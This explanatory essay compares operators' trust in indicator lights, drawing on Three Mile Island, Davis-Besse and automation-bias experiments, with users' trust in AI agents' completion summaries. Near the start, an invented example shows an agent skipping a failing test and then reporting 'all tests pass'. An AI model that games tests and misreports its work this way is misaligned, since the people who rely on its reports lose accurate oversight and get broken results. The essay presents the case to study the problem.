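# Trust in AI agents' completion summaries compared with trust in indicator lights

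## What is being compared, and what is automation bias?

People who supervise machines mostly learn what a machine has done from a signal the machine produces. In a power station's control room, the signal may be a lamp. An operator sees that the lamp for a certain valve is out and concludes that the valve is shut. A person who has given a programming job to an AI system reads a few lines of prose ending in "Done, all tests pass" and concludes that the job is finished. Either signal can be wrong, and better evidence is usually close by. The operator has other gauges, and the programmer has the changed files and a log of what the system did.

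Psychologists and engineers have studied trust in indicator lights for decades, largely in cockpits and control rooms. They call the characteristic failure automation bias, the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for information. Whether an AI agent's fluent summary produces the same failure is a newer question. Unlike a light, which is either on or off, a summary can name files, give reasons and mention difficulties along the way. It is not obvious whether this detail makes readers more or less careful.

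### Agents, traces and completion summaries

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, such as editing files or operating a browser. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that agents pursue their goals "with little to no human oversight". A user who did not watch the work usually learns about it from the completion summary, the message at the end of a task in which the agent tells the user what it did and whether it succeeded. The trace is the underlying step-by-step record of the agent's actions and their results.

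*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 guide from the AI company Anthropic for people who test agents, distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the agent's environment when it finishes. A flight-booking agent may end with the message "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

An invented case shows how summary, trace and outcome can come apart. The owner of an online shop asks an agent to stop the checkout page from accepting expired discount codes. Some minutes later the agent returns this summary:

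> Done. Checkout now rejects expired discount codes. I updated the date check and ran the full test suite, and all tests pass.

A test, in this sense, is a small program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the right answer. The trace, in outline, looks like this:

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the file that handles discounts | Found the date check |
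| 2 | Rewrote the date check | File saved |
| 3 | Ran 42 tests | 41 passed; the test for a code that expired yesterday failed |
| 4 | Marked the failing test as one to skip | File saved |
| 5 | Ran the tests again | 41 passed, 1 skipped |

Every test that ran in step 5 passed, but the one test relevant to the owner's request had failed, and the shop still accepts yesterday's codes. This is a false completion report, meaning a completion summary that claims work or success that the record or the result contradicts. The owner could find the error by opening the trace at step 3 or by typing an old code into the checkout page, but not by rereading the summary. Typing in an old code is the safer check because it would reveal the fault even if the test suite had no test for expired codes, in which case the trace would show no failure.

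### Command and state indications

A command indication shows what a device was told to do, while a state indication measures what it has actually done. On a cheap motorised garage door, for example, pressing "close" makes a small light on the remote control blink to show that the remote has sent its signal. The light would blink even if a bicycle were blocking the door or the motor had burnt out. A better model has a lamp in the hallway that turns green only when the bottom edge of the door reaches a magnetic contact at floor level. Someone in the hallway sees a small light in both cases and can't tell from its appearance which kind it is.

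In 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the plant's valve lamp showed only that a signal to close had been sent, which makes it a command indication. An online shop's confirmation page is a software equivalent. Anthropic mentions WebArena, a set of browser tasks for testing agents, in which the graders check that the order exists in the shop's own system, not just that a confirmation page appeared.

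A completion summary is harder to classify. It has the form of a state indication, since "all tests pass" describes how things now stand. If the sentence relays the output of a test run, it is a state indication at second hand. If it rests only on the agent's having made the change it set out to make, it is closer to a command indication. It may also have no basis in the trace at all. An operator who learns how a lamp is wired knows what each reading means, but a summary has no fixed link to its evidence for a reader to learn. In the discount example, "I updated the date check" is accurate and "Checkout now rejects expired discount codes" is false, yet the two sentences appear side by side in the same tone.

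### Automation bias and its two errors

The term automation bias comes from aviation research. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used it in *Automation bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots, for errors that arise when automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb. A pilot who reads an automated warning without also scanning the engine gauges has let the warning replace the gauges, instead of using it as one source among several.

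*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this line of research, describes two errors that follow from automation bias. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not report it. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated output despite available evidence against it. The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is an example of an omission error. The ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground, according to *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of the field. A driver who follows a navigation device past a "no entry" sign makes a commission error.

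Skitka considers two explanations for commission errors. People may never look for other information, which she calls a "short-circuited analysis", or they may notice it and discount it in favour of the automated source. A person can also look at contrary evidence without taking it in. The shop owner, for example, might leave the trace closed, or see the failed test and suppose the agent had dealt with it, or scroll past step 3 while thinking about something else.

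An unlit lamp or a "done" message that hides a fault leads mainly to omission errors, because it gives nobody a reason to look for the fault. With summaries, though, omission and commission errors are harder to separate. If the shop owner publishes the new checkout page because the agent reported "all tests pass", the owner has missed a fault that the agent did not report and has also acted on a false statement when the contrary evidence was a click away. The choice of label matters little, since either way the owner checked nothing except the signal.

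Complacency, a related term, means monitoring an automated system over time less closely than its actual reliability warrants, whereas automation bias concerns how a person treats a particular output. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, notes that researchers had typically treated the two separately, and it reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. That description fits the control room well but fits agents less well, because many people hand a task to an agent so that they don't have to watch it, and the completion summary may then be the first thing they look at.

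The *International AI Safety Report* offers the nearest thing to an official view of automation bias in AI. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. Bengio and colleagues conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools. They cite evidence from highly automated tasks and AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and report that such evidence has accumulated since the previous edition in January 2025. They write that people follow wrong advice because they miss signs of a problem or because they trust the system's judgement over their own. A preference for mental shortcuts is a strong predictor of automation bias.

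Bengio and colleagues also say that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. An indicator light and a written summary are different interfaces, so this finding is a reason to compare them, but it doesn't show which produces more bias. Bengio and colleagues mostly discuss examples of advice, suggestions and writing help, which reach people while a decision is still open, whereas a completion summary arrives after the work is done.

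*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) comes closer to that case. It proposes a system in which several agents help programmers review one another's work. One agent writes the description of a pull request (a proposed change to shared code), and another links the change to the issue (a recorded problem) it is meant to solve. The paper predicts that programmers will accept these detailed, authoritative-looking texts without rigorous checks. For example, an agent might link a minor change in the user interface to an unrelated issue. If the programmer approves the link, later stages summarise the change in the wrong context and then choose reviewers with the wrong expertise. This prediction concerns a proposed design and is not based on measurements, but it identifies a problem that a misread lamp need not cause, which is that other agents may use an unchecked text as their starting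 point.

### Trust, reliance and verification

In everyday speech, "trusting" a lamp or an agent can refer to trust, reliance or verification, which can vary separately. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a helper, human or machine, will further one's goals when one is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, in this case accepting the output and proceeding from there. Verification is also a behaviour, and means checking the report against other evidence. A person may rely on a report with or without verifying it. Overreliance means accepting an automated output when it is wrong, which can happen even after a check if the check was poor.

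Lee and See use a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. Circumstances can stop people from acting on their intentions. "Trust guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", Lee and See write. Their example is operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

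In that example, people who are short of time rely on the machine less, because switching it on takes work. Accepting a completion summary takes almost no time, while checking it means opening a trace, reading code or trying out the result. Shortage of time therefore pushes people towards accepting the summary, so someone can sincerely say they distrust an agent and still not check its work.

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without careful evaluation. How closely they checked depended on the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One interviewee knew they were skipping checks and that this was "not good", and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another said that the lapse might go unnoticed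 in very busy periods. With only 12 interviewees, eight of them students, the study cannot show how common this behaviour is, but it is enough to show that an answer on a trust questionnaire and a decision to open the trace are different data.

Dissanayake and colleagues also distinguish feeling vigilant from being vigilant. Their interviewees could stay busy with an agent, approving its commands and telling it to fix whatever did not work, without reasoning about what it produced. This looks like supervision and may feel like it. It counts as verification only if the person sees evidence about whether the agent's report is true, and as good verification only if that evidence could have exposed the fault. The shop owner who opens the checkout page has verified that it loads, but not that it rejects expired codes.

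### The two questions

Comparing indicator lights with summaries raises two questions. The first is which kind of signal leads to less checking. The best evidence is a record of what people looked at, and their statements about trust are a weaker substitute. A control-room operator has training and a wall of other instruments in view, whereas the shop owner may be unable to read code. If the owner checks less, these differences may be the reason, rather than the summary's prose. A fair comparison would hold constant the reliability of the signal, the effort of a check, the stakes and the person's other work.

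The other question is whether less checking is a mistake. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* defines automation bias as reliance "without sufficient scrutiny", and "sufficient" presupposes some standard. Lee and See's standard is calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can really do. Trust can exceed the system's abilities or fall short of them, and both have a price: they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits. For a single report, simple arithmetic gives a rough test. Let *p* be the probability that the report is false, *d* the probability that a check would expose a false report, *L* the loss that catching it would avert, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

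*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one report in 50 is false, that a check exposes four false reports in five, and that an undetected fault takes five hours to repair. A check then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 300 minutes, or 4.8 minutes, of repair time, so a two-minute look at the trace is worthwhile but a half-hour reading of the code is not. If the repair would take a 40-hour week, the average saving is about 38 minutes, and the half-hour reading is worthwhile too. So a user who skips a check has not necessarily made an error, even if the report later turns out to be false. An experimenter who counts only the missed faults leaves out the time people saved by not checking reports that were true.

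In practice, users seldom know *p* or *d*, and skipping checks does not help them learn. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees checked the system's work at first and stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. This is sensible if the user's experience is accurate, but users will mistake a false report for another success if nobody checks it and the fault has not yet caused trouble.

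## What did the Three Mile Island light show, and why was it believed?

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island opened to let steam out of the reactor's cooling system, as it should have, but then failed to close. It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The valve's indicator light had gone out after 13 seconds, and the control room operators thought the valve was shut.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), which reported on 30 October, seven months after the accident, found that the operators, "relying on the indicator light", believed the valve had closed and "did not heed other indications". This is a fair account of why the valve stayed open but a much poorer one of why the core melted, which the commission attributed to a different cause.

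### The valve and its lamp

The reactor heated water under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. The reactor was connected to a tall tank, the pressurizer, which held water with a cushion of steam above it. The steam absorbed changes in the volume of the reactor's water as it warmed and cooled. The relief valve was on top of this tank.

Engineers call this type a pilot-operated relief valve because a small valve (the pilot) works the large one. The pilot has a solenoid, a coil of wire that becomes a magnet when current flows through it. The current opens the pilot, which opens the main valve. When the control system cuts the current, the pilot should close and the main valve should follow.

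The lamp was on when the solenoid had power and off when it did not, so in both states it indicated the command to the valve rather than the valve's position. An unlit lamp meant that the control system had cut the current, whether the main valve had closed or jammed open. The lamp would still have warned the operators if an electrical fault had kept the solenoid powered, because it would have stayed on. On 28 March, however, the electrical part worked and the valve itself stuck open.

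The plant installed the lamp because the valve had stuck open during startup testing. The lamp was labeled "Light on - RC-RV2 open", RC-RV2 being the valve's designation. The label gave no meaning for an unlit lamp, so operators had to infer one, and the obvious inference, that the valve was closed, was wrong.

Training did not correct the mistake, because nobody had taught the operators that the lamp showed whether the solenoid had power, or that they should confirm separately that the main valve had shut. The lamp's fixed wiring did not help operators who did not know how it was wired. In that respect, they were not much better off than someone reading "Done" from an agent. US regulators later required a direct indication of the valve's position.

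### From the first alarm to the closed block valve

The plant was running at 97 percent power when, 36 seconds after 4:00 a.m., the pumps that fed water to its steam generators began to stop. The steam generators are boilers that carry heat away from the reactor. Without that water, the reactor's own water grew hotter and expanded, and at 2,255 pounds per square inch the relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and halted the chain reaction. Radioactive decay still produced heat, at first about 6 percent of the earlier amount. At 13 seconds the pressure had fallen to 2,205 pounds per square inch, the control system cut power to the valve's solenoid, and the lamp went out.

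The shift supervisor William Zewe, the foreman Fred Scheimann, and the control room operators Edward Frederick and Craig Faust had to respond. About two minutes in, as pressure fell sharply, two emergency pumps automatically started forcing around 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute into the reactor. This is high pressure injection, a major safety system meant for this kind of loss of coolant. About two and a half minutes later, Frederick shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The crew then started draining water through a separate line, because they thought the system had too much.

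In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons (120,000 litres) escaped through the relief valve and the drain line, an average of 320 gallons a minute. This was over a third of what the system could hold. The emergency pumps could have supplied roughly three times the leak rate at full flow, but at the reduced flow they supplied less than a third of that rate.

Shortly after 5:00, the four large pumps that circulated water through the core began to shake violently because steam had mixed with the water. The crew feared damage to the pumps and piping, so they shut down two pumps at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. By about 6:00 there was evidence that the metal cladding around some of the fuel had burst, and by 6:15 the water had fallen below the top of the core. At 6:22 the operators closed the block valve, a backup valve on the same line as the relief valve, which stopped the leak.

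It remains unclear who thought of closing the block valve. Leland Rogers, the site representative of the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, recalled asking about the valve in a conference call shortly after 6:00. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, did not know its position and sent someone to check, and word came back that it was shut. Frederick credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but he also testified that he and his colleagues closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to do, which would mean the leak ended without anyone having worked out that the lamp was misleading. In another version, a newcomer who had not spent two hours believing the relief valve was shut saw that the pipe below it was too hot and recognized what the crew had missed.

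### The readings that contradicted the lamp

The most direct evidence was the temperature of the discharge pipe, which ran from the relief valve to a drain tank on the floor of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. Steam leaking through an open valve keeps this pipe hot. The temperature display was behind the seven-foot-high instrument panel, so the operators could not see it from the front. The plant had also not designated the display for use after an accident, and the operators had not been trained to use it that way.

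The crew still knew the pipe was hot. Zewe later recalled readings of around 230°F (110°C), and recorded data show the temperature reached 285°F (141°C). Under one emergency procedure, 200°F (93°C) indicated an open relief valve, and another called for closing the block valve at 130°F (54°C).

Zewe and his crew had two reasons for dismissing the readings, one of which was a known leak. Operators testified that the pipe normally ran hot because the relief valve or some other valve was leaking slightly. Zewe had found a reading of about 198°F in the plant's logs and remembered others just over 200°F. If these figures are typical, the pipe was normally well above the 130°F limit and close to the 200°F one, so the operators were used to seeing readings that required action and not acting on them.

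Zewe's other reason was residual heat. The valve had opened at the start of the accident, and he expected the pipe to take some time to cool. This was reasonable in the first minutes but became less so as the morning went on, because the pipe should have cooled if steam had stopped flowing through it. Checking again later would have helped to distinguish leftover heat from a continuing leak.

The drain tank also gave evidence of the leak as it filled with the escaping steam and water. At 4:11 an alarm signalled a high level in the building's sump, the pit that collects leaks. At 4:15 a disc designed to burst under excess pressure gave way and let the tank's contents onto the building's floor. The President's Commission found that some key indicators relevant to the accident were on the back of the control panel, so operators had to leave the main controls to read them. The crew at the front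 learned of the trouble mainly through the water.

Soon afterwards Frederick took a call from the neighbouring auxiliary building, where an instrument showed more than six feet of water in the sump. He queried the control room computer and got the same answer, but this second source confirmed only that there was water in the sump. As a precaution, he recommended stopping the two sump pumps, since he did not know where the water came from and it might be radioactive. Nobody connected the water with the relief valve, and the crew could deal with it as a separate problem without having to explain it away. They treated the rising temperature and pressure inside the building in much the same way, by turning on its cooling equipment and fans.

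The third contradiction was in the main readings the operators used to run the reactor. Pressure in the cooling system was falling while the water level in the pressurizer was rising. Normally the two move together, because extra pressure squeezes the steam cushion and the water rises. But steam was escaping through a hole at the top of the pressurizer, so the pressure dropped and water rose to take the steam's place. Five and a half minutes into the accident, water in the reactor began turning to steam, which pushed still more water into the pressurizer.

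According to Devanney's online history of the accident, the steam did not follow the water because the pipe to the pressurizer dipped and rose again like the drain under a sink, which trapped the steam on the reactor's side. He notes that no instrument measured the water level in the core, so the operators inferred it from the level in the pressurizer. Their manuals, training and simulator all supported the inference. On the simulator, pressure and level always moved in the same direction. If a trainee let the pressurizer fill completely, a condition called "going solid", the simulator stopped.

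Frederick took the rising level as a sign of overfilling, and testified that it "led me to believe that the high pressure injection was excessive". Falling pressure should have suggested the opposite, but the crew gave it less weight because their training had emphasised the danger of going solid. Kunder, who arrived at about 4:45, noticed that the two readings conflicted. He had never seen a high level together with low pressure, and he said of the two measurements, "They have always performed consistently." Noticing the conflict did not lead him to the valve, since he would also have needed to know of a fault that could make both readings correct at once.

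The pressurizer level therefore had the same weakness as the lamp. The crew used it to judge how much water was in the core, which no instrument measured, and it had been a good guide in every situation they had met or rehearsed. The gauge was accurate, but the crew were wrong to treat a full pressurizer as proof of a full core.

### The same failure at Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant near Toledo, Ohio, with a nearly identical Babcock & Wilcox reactor. According to Devanney, its operators had no direct indication of the valve's position either and assumed it was closed. They too saw the pressurizer level climb while pressure fell, and after six minutes they stopped the injection pumps, as their training required.

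About ten minutes in, pressure abruptly stopped falling, although nobody had done anything to stop it. The shift supervisor, Mike Derivan, realised that water in the core must be boiling and that the bubbles were pushing water into the pressurizer. This contradicted his training, and he still did not know the cause. At 23 minutes he heard that pressure was rising in the containment building. He inferred that steam was entering through the relief valve and ordered the block valve closed. The President's Commission puts the closure at approximately 20 minutes after the valve stuck, which is consistent with Devanney's timing because Devanney counts from the start of the event.

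Pressure in the containment building was also rising at Three Mile Island about 20 minutes into the accident, and the crew responded with cooling and fans. Derivan may have reacted differently partly because he had already stopped believing that a full pressurizer meant a full core. When he heard about the building pressure, he was looking for a leak or something like it, whereas Zewe's crew still believed they had too much water.

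Derivan's crew was not simply better than the one at Three Mile Island. They stopped injection just as Frederick did, and according to Devanney they didn't restart it even after they had found the leak. They also had far more room for error, because Davis-Besse was operating at only 9 percent power and its core had much less heat to remove. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memorandum that if the same event had happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have come uncovered.

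A third case comes closer to a test of the lamp. In August 1974 a relief valve stuck open at Beznau, a Swiss plant with a Westinghouse reactor. Devanney reports that the operators identified the fault in three minutes. A reader commenting below his article, citing the Rogovin Report from a separate US inquiry into Three Mile Island, adds that Beznau's control room had a mechanical indication of the valve's position. This would be a state indication in the strict sense, and one would expect it to lead to quick discovery. But the three plants differed in equipment and crews as well as in their indicators, and the crucial detail about Beznau is second-hand, so I would not read the gap between three minutes and 142 as a measure of the benefit of better wiring.

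The lesson of the Davis-Besse event mostly stayed at that plant. Its owner changed the emergency procedure to require operators to make sure there was no leak, such as a stuck-open relief valve, before stopping the injection pumps. This was the point where Frederick later went wrong. At Babcock & Wilcox, Devanney writes, an engineer named Joe Kelly proposed in November 1977 that the company inform its other customers. A colleague replied that the Davis-Besse operators had done the right thing. Bert Dunn, who headed the company's work on emergency core cooling, sent a stronger memo in February 1978 and then revised instructions, but the company did not pass them on.

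The President's Commission lists further warnings that never reached the utilities, from a Nuclear Regulatory Commission official and a Tennessee Valley Authority engineer who had analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure. In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, one writer recalls recognising the stuck valve from television news pictures that week and being "in disbelief that TMI did not know what had happened at Davis Besse".

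### Is "they trusted the light" a fair summary?

The President's Commission that investigated the accident blamed a series of human, institutional and mechanical failures. It found that the operators' improper decisions turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but also that deficient training had left them unprepared. These explanations do not all account for the same mistakes.

Alarm overload is the most familiar of these explanations. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and once jammed. One shift supervisor testified that even on ordinary days there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," Faust recalled. The alarms must have made it harder to think, and they may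 well explain some missed signals, but they do not explain the crew's response to readings they noticed and discussed. Zewe knew about the hot pipe, Frederick had confirmed the water in the sump, and the crew were acting on the pressurizer level from the first minutes.

The plant's design explains more about the lamp. Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, had never systematically evaluated how well the control room would work in a serious accident. One of the operators complained about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but the utility took no corrective action. A lamp that showed the valve's measured position would have prevented the false belief that the valve was closed, provided someone looked at the lamp.

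The same crew also overlooked lights that were correct. Emergency pumps had started up to supply the steam generators with water, but a closed valve on each of the two lines blocked the flow. Two lights on the panel showed that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. Eight minutes into the accident, Faust noticed the lights and opened the valves. The delay added to the confusion but had no significant effect on the outcome. A general tendency to believe the lights would not have caused this error. Faust corrected it by reading them, so the crew had good reason to depend on them.

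Procedures and training come closer to explaining why nobody tested the belief that the relief valve had shut. Closing the block valve would have tested it. Little would have changed if the relief valve had already shut, but if it was still open, the leak would have stopped and pressure would have begun to rise, as it did at 6:22. The check was easy and the stakes were high, so it was worth making even if a stuck valve was unlikely. Yet the plant's emergency procedure for a stuck-open relief valve did not state that coolant would keep escaping unless someone closed the block valve. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid too little attention to leaks of this size.

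Trust in the light is least useful for explaining the core damage. The President's Commission concluded that the damage "would have been prevented in spite of a stuck-open PORV" (the relief valve) if the operators had not cut back high pressure injection. They cut it back because of the pressurizer level and their fear of going solid. An automatic safety system had responded correctly and the crew overrode it, which is close to the opposite of automation bias. The crew still misunderstood the situation after closing the block valve. They did not restart injection for almost another hour, and by 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core may have been above the water.

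The lamp contributed to the mistake about the relief valve. In his testimony, Zewe gave two reasons for ignoring the hot pipe. One was a known leak, which would have made a high reading seem ordinary even in a control room without a lamp. The other was residual heat, which was a good explanation only if the valve had since closed, and the crew's main evidence for that was the unlit lamp. In Skitka's terms, the crew found contrary information and then discounted it. They interpreted the temperature reading by assuming the lamp was right, so they could no longer use the reading to check the lamp.

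## How often do operators check an automated indication in experiments?

Three Mile Island shows how one crew behaved, but not how many other crews would have believed the lamp, or whether Zewe would have acted on the pipe's high temperature if the panel had lacked a lamp for the relief valve. Psychologists have studied such questions in simulators, where they choose when the automation will be wrong and record how each person responds.

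In the best-documented experiments, the automation combined an alarm with a written message that named the fault or recommended a response, so the results may not fully apply to plain indicator lights. They may apply better to completion summaries, which are also written claims, although the messages in the experiments were about a fault in progress rather than a finished job.

### Events that the automation did not announce

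The simplest case is a failure that the automation does not report. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) compared operators whose automation had constant reliability with operators whose automation varied in reliability. After about 20 minutes, the operators with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the automation's failures. When monitoring was the only task, the difference disappeared and people detected failures very efficiently. Constant reliability made people less watchful only when they had other tasks, as the crew at Three Mile Island certainly did.

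People might also miss some events without automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka also describes in the report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simplified flight simulation. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that displayed a message when they needed to respond. There were 100 events over eight short flights, and the aid failed to announce six of them. The map and gauges were on the same screen as the aid's messages and were always accurate. The experimenters had told the aided students this, and also that the aid could fail.

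The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), while the unaided students missed 0.18 (3 percent). Since both groups had the same gauges and the same events, the aid must have caused most of the misses. Over all 100 events, though, the aided students gave more correct responses, about 89 against 84, so they had some reason to depend on the aid.

On six further events, the aid displayed an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, or 65 percent. One student followed none, and 23 percent of the group followed all six. They did so even though they thought the aid was less reliable than it was. On average, they estimated that it announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. Students who believed it failed more often made fewer errors, so distrust helped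 somewhat, but the typical student still relied on the aid for much of the monitoring.

### Obeying an alarm and relying on silence

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes Joachim Meyer's distinction between two responses to warning systems. Compliance means acting when the alarm goes off, as when a driver pulls over because the oil light comes on. Reliance, in a narrower sense than Lee and See's, means taking no precautions when the system indicates that all is well, as when a driver never looks at the dipstick because the light stays off.

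Experience with an alarm can teach operators to ignore it when it sounds and trust it when it is silent. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, write that false alarms commonly lead people to neglect automation, and that such alarms often arise because designers ignore how rare the fault is. For example, suppose a hypothetical alarm detects 99 percent of faults and sounds falsely in 1 percent of fault-free hours. If a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, then in 100,000 hours the alarm sounds 1,098 times, and only 99 of those alarms are genuine. It is silent for the other 98,902 hours, only one of which contains a fault.

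Operators' trust in an indicator lamp is justified on average but can be misplaced at particular moments. A relief valve can stick open only after it has opened, so in the minute after a pressure surge, an unlit lamp is much weaker evidence that the valve is closed than it is during normal operation. Operators who judge the lamp by its long-term record will be overconfident just after a surge, when its accuracy matters most.

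Trusting an unlit lamp is reliance in Meyer's sense, and so is trusting a "done" message. Acting on a summary that ends with "two tests still fail" would be compliance. Unlike an unlit lamp, a "done" message contains a visible claim, often a specific one, that the user can compare with other evidence. This makes it similar to a written diagnosis, so experiments on missed alarms and on wrong diagnoses are both relevant.

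Bahner and colleagues tested both in one experiment. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one for not following instructions. Each student supervised a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. The system ran by itself until something broke, such as a valve or a sensor. An aid then raised an alarm and displayed a diagnosis with a list of steps for dealing with the fault. To check the diagnosis, the student could open tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent readings. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, and disappeared after ten seconds.

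This arrangement let the researchers log which evidence each person opened and when. It also meant that people had to choose to look at the evidence, which is more like opening an agent's trace than glancing at a gauge.

All the students heard a warning that the aid might fail. For half of them, it also failed during training, raising no alarm for two of the ten faults. The main session lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth and displayed a wrong diagnosis for the last. In the quiet periods of this session, the students who had experienced failures in training opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for those who had only heard the warning.

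At the tenth fault, 80 percent of the students who had only heard the warning failed to notice the problem before it became extremely critical, compared with 18 percent of those who had already met such failures. Experiencing that single failure was more effective than the warning, and by the thirteenth fault the first group's rate had fallen to 22 percent.

By the fourteenth fault, all the students had experienced two faults that the aid failed to report, and they had evidently learned to look for problems without an alarm. Yet 74 percent of them still accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis and sent the repair order it recommended, at about the same rate in both groups.

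### What people opened before accepting a diagnosis

In the first nine faults of that experiment, the students opened on average 60 percent of the readings relevant to the diagnosis. Those who later accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened 49 percent, and those who later rejected it had opened 89 percent. This suggests that people who check less when the automation is right are more likely to accept its diagnosis when it is wrong. However, only about six students rejected the diagnosis, and a fifth of those who accepted it had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

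*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) looked more closely at this second group. Its first experiment used a revised version of the same simulation with 56 engineering students, 42 with an aid and 14 without. All of them spent a four-and-a-half-hour session learning to identify and manage the faults, and passed a test on it. The experimenters warned the aided students to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

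The aid was right for 18 faults in a row, and the students checked it well, opening on average about 93 percent of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis. Over time they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, which was sensible. Taken alone, this part of the experiment showed little sign of automation bias.

When the aid then displayed a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 students who had no aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to expose the error but still accepted the diagnosis. The other seven had left out at least one of those readings.

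Counting who opened the evidence would have classified those 11 students as careful. The same problem would affect any study that measured verification by whether users opened an agent's trace.

Error rates vary widely between these experiments, even though the simulation is nearly the same. Manzey and colleagues report a range of 21 to 75 percent of participants in two earlier studies and 43 percent in their own first experiment. The samples are small, and the researchers changed the aid and the procedure between experiments. The checking scores are also not directly comparable, because the 60 percent figure counts all relevant readings and the 93 percent figure counts only the necessary ones. The experiments are good evidence that trained and forewarned people often accept a wrong diagnosis, but they do not establish a single rate that would apply to control rooms or programming.

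### Looking without noticing

The students' timing may help explain why some of them opened the contrary evidence and still accepted the diagnosis. Those who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, as if something had surprised them, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. The second group seemed to be opening the readings without really checking them, but timing is only indirect evidence of what they were thinking.

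In the second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues therefore stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had just seen. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) had already presented the same experiment, so the two papers are one piece of evidence. The 2010 paper adds that students had to pass a 45-minute skills test to take part, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the errors.

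Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of them said the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the display had shown a much lower value. Only one of the 11 knew that the evidence contradicted the aid, and he could give no clear reason for following it. Among the 77 students who caught the error, only four could not recall every reading they had checked.

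Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing", by analogy with people who look straight at an object and fail to notice it. There were few cases, and because the interview came after the decision, some students may have seen the reading and then misremembered it. Even so, misremembering the reading as one that matches the diagnosis is a form of the same problem.

Professional pilots misremember evidence too. In a 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes misled them, for example with a false warning of an engine fire. When the pilots later described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that would accompany a real fire but had not been present. A pilot may thus sincerely report having confirmed a warning with evidence that did not exist, which is a good reason to prefer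 logs of behaviour to people's accounts of it.

Philosophical work on responsibility uses a distinction much like Skitka's between failing to look at evidence and discounting it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls the first weak automation bias, which it links to negligence, and the second strong automation bias. The four students who looked without noticing the contradiction fit neither description well. They consulted the evidence, so "negligent" seems harsh, but they were no more aware of the contradiction than someone who had never looked.

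Skitka's scenario experiments suggest that the strong kind is fairly rare when the evidence is plain. In one of them, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft with two engines. A computer indicated that the first engine was on fire, while the gauges indicated that the second was failing. The students decided which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, which each stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were. They generally followed whichever was more reliable, and on average they showed no preference for the computer.

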